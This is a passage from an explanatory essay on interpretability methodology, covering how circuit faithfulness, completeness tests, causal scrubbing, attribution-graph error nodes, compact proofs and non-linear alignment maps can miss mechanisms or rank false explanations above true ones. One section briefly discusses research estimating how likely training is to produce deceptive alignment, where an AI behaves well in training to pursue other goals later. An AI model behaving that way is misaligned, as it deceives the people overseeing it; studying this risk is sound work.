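When data don't fit a theory, a physicist can blame the instrument, and a social scientist can blame the sample or the many influences on a vote that surveys don't record. These explanations are often correct, so a single misfit rarely overturns a theory.

For a neural network, most of them are unavailable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that observations of a network are exact, experiments on it are perfectly reproducible, and researchers can intervene at any point. If candidate A predicts "yes" on an interchange test and the network outputs "no", it will output "no" every time the test is repeated. Each of the 22 failures is a specific pair of inputs that anyone can rerun and analyze.

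Some statistical uncertainty remains, because the tests are a sample from μ. With 22 errors in 100 tests, the long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 31 per cent. But tests are easy to run, and 10,000 of them would narrow the range to less than two percentage points.

The 10 per cent allowance in the example therefore needs a different justification from the one it would have in physics. It represents the team's tolerance of simplification, or its doubts about the alignment map, rather than noise in the measurements. Whether A passes depends on the size of this allowance. If the team had allowed 20 per cent, a true candidate would be wrong on 22 or more tests about 35 times in 100, and A would pass comfortably. The ranking would stay the same, with odds of 4^18, or about 7 × 10^10 to 1, still in favour of A. A team that sets the allowance after seeing the results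 can choose one large enough to cover any residual.

Ruling out measurement noise doesn't prove that the mechanism is missing from the candidates. The right algorithm may be among them but incorrectly aligned with the network. The intervention may push the network into a state it would never reach on its own. Or the explanation may deliberately omit a minor detail. Full access to the network lets researchers investigate each possibility with further experiments, whereas a political scientist can't rerun the 2008 election with one variable changed.

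Another difference affects Kitcher's demand for a rival. A network always has one explanation with no residual, the full list of its parameters and operations. So every simplified explanation has a rival that fits perfectly but that nobody can understand. Researchers know that a better account than A exists, but not whether any account is both better than A and simple enough to be useful.

### Is it worth using a model that is probably wrong?

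Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has defended working with specific mechanistic models even when they are probably false. His example is the idea that an advanced AI system might work by explicit search, considering many possible actions and choosing the one that scores best on some objective. Hubinger would always bet that a network does something weirder than this, because "something weirder" covers nearly all the possibilities.

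The catch-all hypothesis has most of the probability, but it has no likelihood because it predicts nothing. Hubinger concludes that researchers should make many specific claims about internal structure while expecting them to be wrong, because a false model that has some plausible relationship to reality can still predict well. He also suggests building several independent models and trusting the predictions they agree on. He did this when estimating how likely training is to produce deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. He assumed in one model that the outcome depends heavily on the path training takes, and in the other that it hardly does, and reached similar conclusions from both.

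The example with 100 tests supports the first part of the defence. Candidate A is almost certainly false by the team's own standard, yet it correctly predicts 78 of the 100 outcomes, far more than "something else" can predict. It would be a mistake to discard A before finding a replacement. Dellsén takes the same view of the best candidate as a working hypothesis. Without specific predictions, a team would also have no failures to learn from.

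Agreement between A and B is less dependable evidence that a prediction is right. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree on about 56 per cent of tests and are right on 84 per cent of those, compared with 78 per cent for A overall. But if B's 40 mistakes include all 22 of A's, the two agree on 82 tests and are right on 60 of them, or 73 per cent, so A's predictions are less reliable when B agrees than they are on average.

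The value of agreement between false models depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Models written by the same few people in the same vocabulary of heads, features and linear directions are likely to omit the same things. Their agreement on a prediction may reflect only those shared omissions, which would leave the bad lot problem unsolved. Hubinger considered both of his models of training probably wrong but described them as relatively independent, so their agreement is some evidence for the prediction. It is hard to tell how much without cases in which the prediction could be checked.

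An average accuracy of 78 per cent can also hide where a model fails. If all of A's 22 errors fall among 25 tests of one unusual kind, then A is perfect on the ordinary tests and wrong on 88 per cent of the unusual ones. This may not matter for predicting everyday outputs, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use A to argue that the network will never do a certain thing in rare circumstances. That argument requires that no other mechanism is at work, and a false model's useful predictions give no reason to believe that.

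## Can a poor fit reveal that the true mechanism is missing?

Researchers can score an explanation by measuring how far it disagrees with the network under the same conditions, instead of comparing it with other candidate explanations. If a large disagreement remains after they have ruled out a bad alignment map and a careless intervention, the true mechanism is probably not among their candidates. However, the available tests cover different conditions, and an omission that shows up clearly in one test can go undetected in another.

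### Completeness

The standard example comes from indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to work out that John gave something to Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small does this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a few "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The full network scored the right name above the wrong one by an average of 3.56. The circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it recovered 87 per cent of the gap.

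The researchers then knocked out all the name movers at once. To their surprise, the gap shrank by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which don't normally copy the name to the output, had started doing so.

Faithfulness can't reveal this kind of redundancy. Suppose a network runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either one works. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness criterion. For every subset K of the circuit C, the incompleteness score

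|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where M is the full network and F is the average gap between the two names. In the example, let K be the whole of C₁. Nothing remains of the proposed circuit, so its score collapses, while the network carries on using C₂. A large remainder of this sort means that something outside the circuit can do the work of the parts that the researchers removed.

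A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the incompleteness scores were small and the circuit looked complete. They then used a greedy search, choosing heads one at a time to maximise the score, and reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original gap. The highest-scoring subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. So the researchers knew their account was incomplete, but the test gave them little idea what was missing.

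"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative heads, which make the right answer less likely. This circuit came within 0.1 of the full network, closer than the 26-head circuit did, even though testing random subsets of its heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. Someone choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness would have picked the less complete one.

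The completeness test also has limitations. Wang and colleagues never knocked out the MLPs, even though the network can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. Because the MLPs stay in both the circuit and the full network, their contribution may cancel when the test takes the difference in performance. A large score can also come from backup components that become active only after others are knocked out, in which case the circuit may still be a fair account of the intact network.

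Search methods that corrupt one connection at a time can miss such backups too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines such tests with the reverse experiment, which starts from a corrupted run and restores parts of it. Restoring either path brings the answer back, so this experiment can reveal both. In the paper's experiments, connections that behave like a logical OR typically linked several backup paths.

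### Causal scrubbing

The completeness criterion tests where a computation happens but not which algorithm it follows. *Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests both. Each of its hypotheses consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed algorithm, and a correspondence between their nodes.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and we hypothesize that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, part D checks whether either condition holds, and part C is irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, then on the input (5, 6, 7) we can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. We can replace C's activation with the one from any other input.

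The scrubbing algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run. An interchange intervention usually tests a predicted change in the output, whereas scrubbing tests the prediction that performance will stay the same. The remainder is the difference between the network's average performance before and after scrubbing. If it is large, the network depends on some distinction that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Perhaps A stores the size of the first number and a later part uses it, so swapping 5 for 8 changes the answer.

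A small remainder is harder to interpret, because the algorithm only uses the hypothesis to decide which inputs are equivalent at each node. If we had claimed that A checks whether the first number is 3 or less, the permitted swaps at A would have been the same. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. Vague hypotheses also leave small remainders, because they permit few swaps. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single unexplained step leaves no remainder at all. Redwood Research suggests starting with broad claims and making them more specific while watching the score, which at least shows where an explanation begins to fail.

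### Error nodes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic make the remainder part of the explanation. They produce attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that lead to one output on one prompt. To draw them, they replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs each MLP's output from a small number of active features. For an 18-layer test model, the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. (They restricted this set to cases that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.)

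Half is too few for studying the original, so for each prompt they add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct:

MLP output = reconstruction from features + error

With these corrections, and with attention patterns copied from the original run, the replacement model's output exactly matches the original model's. The errors appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing connections but no incoming ones. The graph shows how much of the output depends on these nodes, and a large share means that the features have missed much of the computation on that prompt. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that error nodes often account for a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially on complex or rare prompts. Error nodes have no labels, and the graph doesn't show what produced them.

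The exact match is no evidence for the explanation, because even useless features would produce one once the errors were added back. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected model may use different mechanisms from the original. They tested for this by changing features and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts. The effects broadly agreed with the predictions, with some deviations.

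Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, its graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns, which their method doesn't explain. This omission produces no error node because the copied patterns are exactly right. Error nodes measure only what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so a graph with tiny errors could still omit much of the mechanism.

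### Statistical tests of circuits

No circuit matches a network perfectly, so researchers need some way to decide how much disagreement is too much. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the question into three significance tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full network should outperform each other about equally often. A circuit fails if the data show that it wins on less than 40 per cent or more than 60 per cent of inputs.
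- **Independence.** After researchers knock out the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full network's performance. If the two still vary together, some relevant information lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path, which is presumably irrelevant.

They ran the tests on six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained networks. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one for predicting variable names in Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI circuit and the year-comparison circuit failed all three, although both were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the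 network's connections.

The independence test matters most for detecting a missing mechanism. The IOI circuit fails this test, which fits well with the incompleteness that Wang and colleagues had found by searching. A circuit that fails the minimality test has the opposite fault, because it contains too much. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the year-comparison circuit without making it less faithful.

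The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outperforms the network but ignores by how much. A circuit that is slightly better than the network on half the prompts and far worse on the other half would pass, while one that is slightly worse on every prompt would fail.

Passing an equivalence or independence test also shows only that the data didn't reveal a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference, and with few enough prompts almost any circuit would pass. The tests' settings, such as the 10-point tolerance and the 5 per cent significance level, are conventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a less arbitrary comparison with the results of the same analysis on networks with randomised weights. Twenty such networks are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level. But passing this test would show only that an explanation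 fits better than it would by chance, and a large part of the mechanism could still be missing.

### Explanations as proofs

All of these tests rely on a sample of inputs, whereas an approach called compact proofs covers every input. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used it in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* to judge competing explanations of the same networks. Their verifier is a program that takes a network's parameters and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false.

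The verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer outscores every other answer.
3. It calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs on which the margin is larger than this difference. On those inputs the real network must be right.

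For example, if the margin is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the right answer is still ahead by at least 2. If the difference could be 6, the verifier can't prove anything about that input.

Running the network on every input also gives its accuracy, with no explanation needed. Researchers therefore look at both the gap between the bound and the true accuracy and the time the verifier takes. An explanation that saves no time over brute force hasn't simplified anything. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard to earlier accounts of networks that add numbers modulo 59 or a similar number. Those accounts didn't explain how the MLP worked, so checking them meant evaluating the MLP on every possible input.

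### One hundred networks trained on S₅

Wu and colleagues studied small networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and performing one after another always gives one of the 120. Together they form the group S₅. Each network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the combined one, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

Two teams had already proposed different explanations of such networks. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and selects the answer that matches the product. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network's neurons rule out wrong answers by sorting rearrangements into classes called cosets. One coset, for example, contains all the rearrangements that send the second object to the fourth place.

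Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had overlooked. It involves five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Each rearrangement corresponds to a matrix that moves these points onto one another, just as a third of a full turn moves each corner of an equilateral triangle to the next. Each neuron responds to how far one of the points lies along a fixed direction after the move.

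This explains what the earlier teams had seen. Chughtai and colleagues observed that the neurons' values come from matrices. Stander and colleagues observed that the values are the same for all 24 rearrangements that send a single point to the same place, because they depend only on where that point goes. Neither team had worked out how the neurons combine. According to the new explanation, there is a neuron for every ordered pair of points, 25 in the simplest case, and all of them use the same direction. When the network adds their contributions, the score of a candidate answer z depends only on x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, where ⋆ means combining and ⁻¹ means undoing. This expression leaves all five objects in place exactly when z is correct. The idealised network therefore has the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and the verifier can find that margin by running the network once.

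The new explanation also accounts for a previously unexplained pattern in the earlier data, where networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common type needs only five points and 25 neurons, while the rare one needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, whose average accuracy was 100 per cent. The bound from the coset explanation was 0 per cent for every one of them. The coset explanation leaves out the networks' bias term, a constant that each network adds to its scores. To test whether this was the reason, the team trained more networks without a bias term, but the bounds were still useless. With the new explanation, the bound was near 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 per cent for the rest. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

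The researchers then inspected the failures. In some networks, the direction varied between neurons when it should have been constant. These networks also had larger weights and less confident answers, so training had probably settled on a poor solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the explanation in at least one of these ways. The average bound was 91.7 per cent for the other 55, compared with 50.4 per cent for all 100.

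These averages imply that the 45 departing networks had bounds near zero, so the verifier detected essentially all of them. Of the other networks, only 45 reached a bound of 95 per cent or more, while about ten seemed to fit the explanation but had lower bounds. Some of those ten may have an unnoticed departure, or their bounds may just be loose.

Here, the poor fit clearly revealed that mechanisms were missing. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described, so a researcher who checked only those properties would have thought they understood every network. The failed proofs prompted a closer look, but they didn't supply the missing mechanisms. Wu and colleagues say they don't fully understand the networks in which the direction varies, and they can only speculate about the missing pairs.

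They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. The coset explanation can't be true of these networks, because 53 is prime, so the group has no subgroups that give useful cosets. The table gives the average accuracy over 128 runs.

| Change to the network | Rearrangements (S₅) | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two input embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
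| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The pattern is the same in both columns, so these interventions would have supported the coset explanation even where it is impossible.

Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions and proofs have complementary strengths. A failed intervention is strong evidence against an explanation, but a successful one is only weak evidence for it. A tight bound from a proof is strong evidence for an explanation, while a bound of zero is weak evidence against it, because the verifier has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves unspecified and a cleverer proof might not need to. The coset account, for example, received a bound of 0 per cent even though its observations about individual neurons were correct. The inspection of the weights is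 therefore more convincing evidence of real departures than the zero bounds are.

### What a remainder leaves open

Averaging can hide a failure completely. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing the circuit's average gap between names, taken over all prompts, with the network's. If the circuit's gap were 2 too large on half the prompts and 2 too small on the others, the measured error would be zero. Shi and colleagues avoid this by comparing the circuit and the network on each prompt, but failures on a rare type of prompt could still contribute too little to affect the overall result.

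The choice of prompts also limits the result. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design a harder version of the IOI task. Before the sentence in which John gives something away, they inserted another that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". Since both names now occur twice, looking for duplicates no longer singles out John. The network preferred the wrong name on 23 per cent of these prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues had predicted this successfully, but the test also showed the limits of their analysis, because heads that normally respond to the repeated "John" now responded to the second "Mary" too, which could never have happened in the original prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on two-person IOI prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such prompts and −0.62 on prompts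 with three people.

The choice of intervention matters just as much. When Shi and colleagues patched in activations from altered prompts, knocking out the whole network did less damage on the IOI and year-comparison tasks than knocking out the circuit alone. The effect disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, compares the general problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, however often it is done, but a magnet will. In the same way, an explanation may have no remainder because researchers haven't tried the intervention that would produce one.

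### Unstated assumptions

Readers can allow for these limits only if a paper states its assumptions clearly. Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, checked how often papers do so. They list three assumptions that a causal claim from activation patching needs. Circuit completeness means the chosen components account for all the causal pathways. Pathway exclusivity means patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, the way it activated the backup name movers. The third assumption is that the metric reflects the property of interest.

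Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four not at all. Eight of the ten wholly or partly substituted a measure such as faithfulness for an argument that the proposed mechanism was the cause. When they extended the audit to 30 papers, they again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of these papers substituted a measure for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders.

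These figures are rough. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. For the 30, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract rarely mentions a section on assumptions even if the paper has one, so the zero out of 30 adds little evidence. Agreement between the coders was also low, particularly on whether a paper had partially disclosed its assumptions.

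Some of the coding is also debatable. Lin and Liu record that none of the ten papers tested whether its assumptions were false. But one of the ten, *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a greedy search to test directly whether its circuit was complete, and Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit failed, with a score of 3.09. They never explicitly wrote that they assumed the circuit was complete, but reporting the test result was more informative than stating the assumption would have been.

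## When does a false explanation score as well as the true one, or better?

A false explanation may leave no unexplained remainder to prompt researchers to look for a missing mechanism. Even a tiny network can have thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests, and a flexible enough alignment map can make almost any algorithm fit the network. Sometimes a worse circuit scores higher than a better one that is already among the candidates.

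### Thousands of perfect explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or (XOR), then collected as many explanations of the network as they could.

They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each one, they tried to assign a logic gate to every neuron, working forward one layer at a time. An assignment was valid if the gates' values matched the neurons' activations. The average circuit had about 536 valid assignments, for a total of 45,543.

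They also worked in the reverse order, first choosing two algorithms by hand and then searching the network for places where the algorithms' variables might be. They found 159 alignments with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. Both algorithms had such alignments, so a perfect score did not identify the algorithm or its location.

An even smaller network shows how one neuron can have two interpretations. It has two hidden neurons, u = ReLU(p + q) and v = ReLU(p + q − 0.5), and outputs 3u − 4v. An output above 0.5 counts as true.

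| p | q | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose we count u as true when it is at least 1, and v as true only when it is 1.5. Then u computes OR, v computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR. If we instead count u as true only at 2 and v as true from 0.5 upwards, then u computes AND, v computes OR, and the output is still "OR but not AND". Both readings match the network on all four inputs, but they give different accounts of what each neuron computes.

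In this case an interchange intervention can distinguish the two explanations. If we copy u from the source input 1, 1 into the base input 0, 0, then u is 2 and v is 0, so the network outputs 6, which counts as true. The algorithm predicts this correctly if u holds OR, but predicts false if u holds AND. Treating u as OR gives the correct prediction for every possible swap. But the 159 alignments in the larger network had all passed tests of this kind, so interventions don't always rule out all but one explanation.

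The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates, other random seeds, and two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

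These counts are hard to interpret. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection, which exaggerates the disagreement. But the search for interpretations excluded gates spread over several neurons, and in the later experiments it also left out the larger circuits, so it must have missed many explanations. Moreover, a zero-error circuit is only a part of the network that could perform the task alone, and dozens of overlapping parts might be able to do that even if the intact network uses all of them together.

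It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This network is still very different from a transformer, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

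### An alignment map that fits anything

In distributed alignment search (DAS), the alignment map is a rotation, but the theory behind it allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers use that freedom, and proved a discouraging theorem. It has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This is true of text and of digital images.
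- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, each possible output is reachable, in the sense that some setting of that layer's activations makes it the clear winner.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

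Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which it correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention. With that map, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is exactly 1, even if the network uses a different algorithm.

The proof depends on a layer having far more possible activations than there are inputs. Activations are real numbers, so a layer has uncountably many possible states, and uncountably many of them lead to any given output. The inputs are countable, and so are the combinations researchers can make by swapping activations between them.

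The map first gives new coordinates to every state that an input produces, so that each coordinate has a different value for every input. Any one coordinate therefore identifies the input, which determines the value of any variable in any algorithm.

The proof must then handle interventions. Swapping one coordinate between two inputs creates a combination that no input produces, and the map has to translate this combination back into activations. The definition doesn't determine which activations, so the proof picks an unused state from which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. There are always enough unused states because the combinations are countable and the states are uncountable.

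In the earlier example of two-digit addition, copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the output to 32. Even if the network never carries, the map can send that combination of carry and digits to any unused state in which the network outputs 32. For a rival algorithm that predicts some other number, a different map sends the combination to a different state, so each map in effect contains a list of its algorithm's answers.

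Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different activations to different inputs, if we ignore rounding. The reachability assumption can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to give certain tokens the highest score, but this seems rare in practice.

### Perfect scores on networks that can't do the task

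The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To test whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

One of their tests used indirect object identification (IOI). Their candidate algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tried to align it with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. With the non-linear map, untrained models with random weights reached 100 per cent IIA at every size. After full training, IIA was somewhat lower in the two smallest models, which fail to learn the task.

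The algorithm fitted these random models perfectly even though they can't do the task and so don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. This is probably because a random transformer still preserves information about the sentence. The map can read the order of the names from the activations and write back activations that make the model produce the right name. In that case, the map is doing the task and the language model only passes information along.

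On the hierarchical equality task, the most complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80 per cent on random networks, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

The clearest case of a false explanation scoring as well as the true one is in an appendix by Sutter and colleagues. They trained networks to decide whether "(a and b) or (b and c)" is true, where a, b and c are each true if two particular objects are equal. A network could compute "a and b" and "b and c" separately, then combine them with "or". It could also compute "a or c" first, then combine the result with b using "and", which always gives the same answer. They trained each network to use one of these procedures, so they knew which explanation was true.

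With a linear map, the true procedure reached an IIA of about 1 in the layer that training targeted. The false one reached about 0.75 in networks trained to compute the two conjunctions, and about 0.65 in networks trained the other way. With a non-linear map, the difference almost disappeared in the first group and disappeared completely in the second.

Some alignments failed. On hierarchical equality, the algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. To find out why, the researchers checked how well the map fitted its own training examples. It exceeded 99 per cent with 1,000 examples but never got above 55 per cent with 1,280,000, because it couldn't memorise that many answers. So the theorem doesn't mean that every false explanation will score well in practice, and a failure may only mean that the map was too small.

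### Linear maps and their price

The obvious remedy is to go back to linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter model, the non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage of training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. We would expect the linear map's pattern from a method that finds a mechanism only when there is one.

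Allowing only linear maps can exclude the true explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form and that language models represent numbers on a helix and days of the week on a circle. The circle needn't be a problem, because a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains it. But no rotation can separate two variables that share the same directions in a curved arrangement.

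In the equality networks, the natural algorithm's score with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer. The network might have finished with the two intermediate equalities by then, or it might still have held them in a form that no rotation could isolate. With non-linear maps, the algorithm scored almost perfectly in all three layers, but such maps also score well on random networks, so these scores don't distinguish the two possibilities.

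Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and don't claim to have solved it. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant variables are stored linearly. But even the linear map seems to have learned part of the task, since its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

### Patching a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, a 2024 paper by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, raises another worry about linear maps. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, changing a subspace of the activations can alter a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, even when the subspace doesn't control the feature researchers are studying.

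A false explanation can score as well as the true one even in a network with three neurons. Suppose the network receives a number x, sets a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and outputs 2b + c. The output is always x, and it comes from c. Neuron a also carries x but has no effect on the output, while neuron b would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0.

We can also patch the diagonal direction, in which a and b increase equally. If x is 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input, this patch raises both a and b by 2, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had changed x itself. The IIA is perfect, which makes the diagonal look like the place where the network stores x, even though in normal operation the output doesn't depend on a and b is always 0. The patch works because it moves information from a into b, which affects the output when it isn't 0.

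Removing the diagonal would be just as misleading, because it changes a to x/2 and b to −x/2, which reduces the output to 0. We could find the mistake by fixing both neurons at 0 and seeing that the output stays at x, but we would already have to suspect them.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov in 2024. (Atticus Geiger, the lead author of the DAS paper, co-wrote both Makelov's paper and the reply.) According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argue that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a patch, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Méloux and colleagues report that the reply also defends explanations found with DAS as useful because they still let researchers predict and control the model.

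Both sides seem to be right about the three neurons. The diagonal gives reliable control over the output, but anyone who uses it to explain how the network gets from x to its output will learn something false. Defending the explanation as useful therefore doesn't help much if the goal is to recover the mechanism, because by that standard an explanation can succeed without describing what the network normally does.

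### A worse circuit with a better score

All of these false explanations score as well as the true one, or nearly as well. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the worse of two circuits can also score higher on faithfulness.

They compared pairs of circuits of the same size on the same task. For each circuit, they measured faithfulness as the distance between its output distribution and the full network's. They then used 100 new prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full network or, on the year-comparison task, how often it gave a valid year. If the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts, they called the pair misranked.

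They tested the outputs of four automated methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. Two of the methods, ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP), appeared earlier. EAP-IG is EAP with a more careful gradient estimate, and Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in percentage points from choosing the worse circuit. Under resampling, the replacement activations come from other prompts.

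| Method | Resampling | Replacement with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Most of the losses under resampling are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so some of these reversals are probably noise. The two measures also capture different things, since a slight change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied, while a much larger change elsewhere may not.

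But noise can't explain all of the results. Geng and colleagues also made their own candidates by swapping components in and out of known circuits, including circuits from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain a specified mechanism. In one InterpBench task, scoring by replacement with zeros ranked the altered circuit above the built-in mechanism in 72 per cent of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the built-in mechanism did. A researcher who trusted the score would usually have rejected the true mechanism, even though it was among the candidates.

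Such large losses were much rarer under resampling. Among roughly 50,000 pairs of altered circuits from the pretrained models, 333 were misranked with a loss of at least five points. Geng and colleagues also tried two other faithfulness scores, but in many cases all three favoured the worse circuit.

They attribute the reversals to "context distortion". Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit may score well because the replacements disrupt it less than they disrupt its rival. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full network's original signals on connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such restoration made the better circuit score higher, both on the prompts used to find the restoration and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about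 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the misranking, although Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 restorations for each pair and needed only one to work. If the same search can overturn correct rankings nearly as often, the 96 would mostly show that close rankings are fragile. The restored signals may also contain information that the circuit could not have computed, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

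Their yardstick, agreement with the network on new prompts, also has a weakness, which they acknowledge. It measures behaviour, so a circuit could agree with the network every time while working differently. They measured agreement under resampling too, so the yardstick itself involves an altered context. On one of the four tasks, completing Python documentation, the circuit people had found by hand agreed with the network only 34 per cent of the time, and several automated methods did better on average. The study shows that faithfulness often fails to pick the circuit that behaves most like the network, but it can't show how often faithfulness fails to pick the right mechanism.

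### Can simplicity break the tie?

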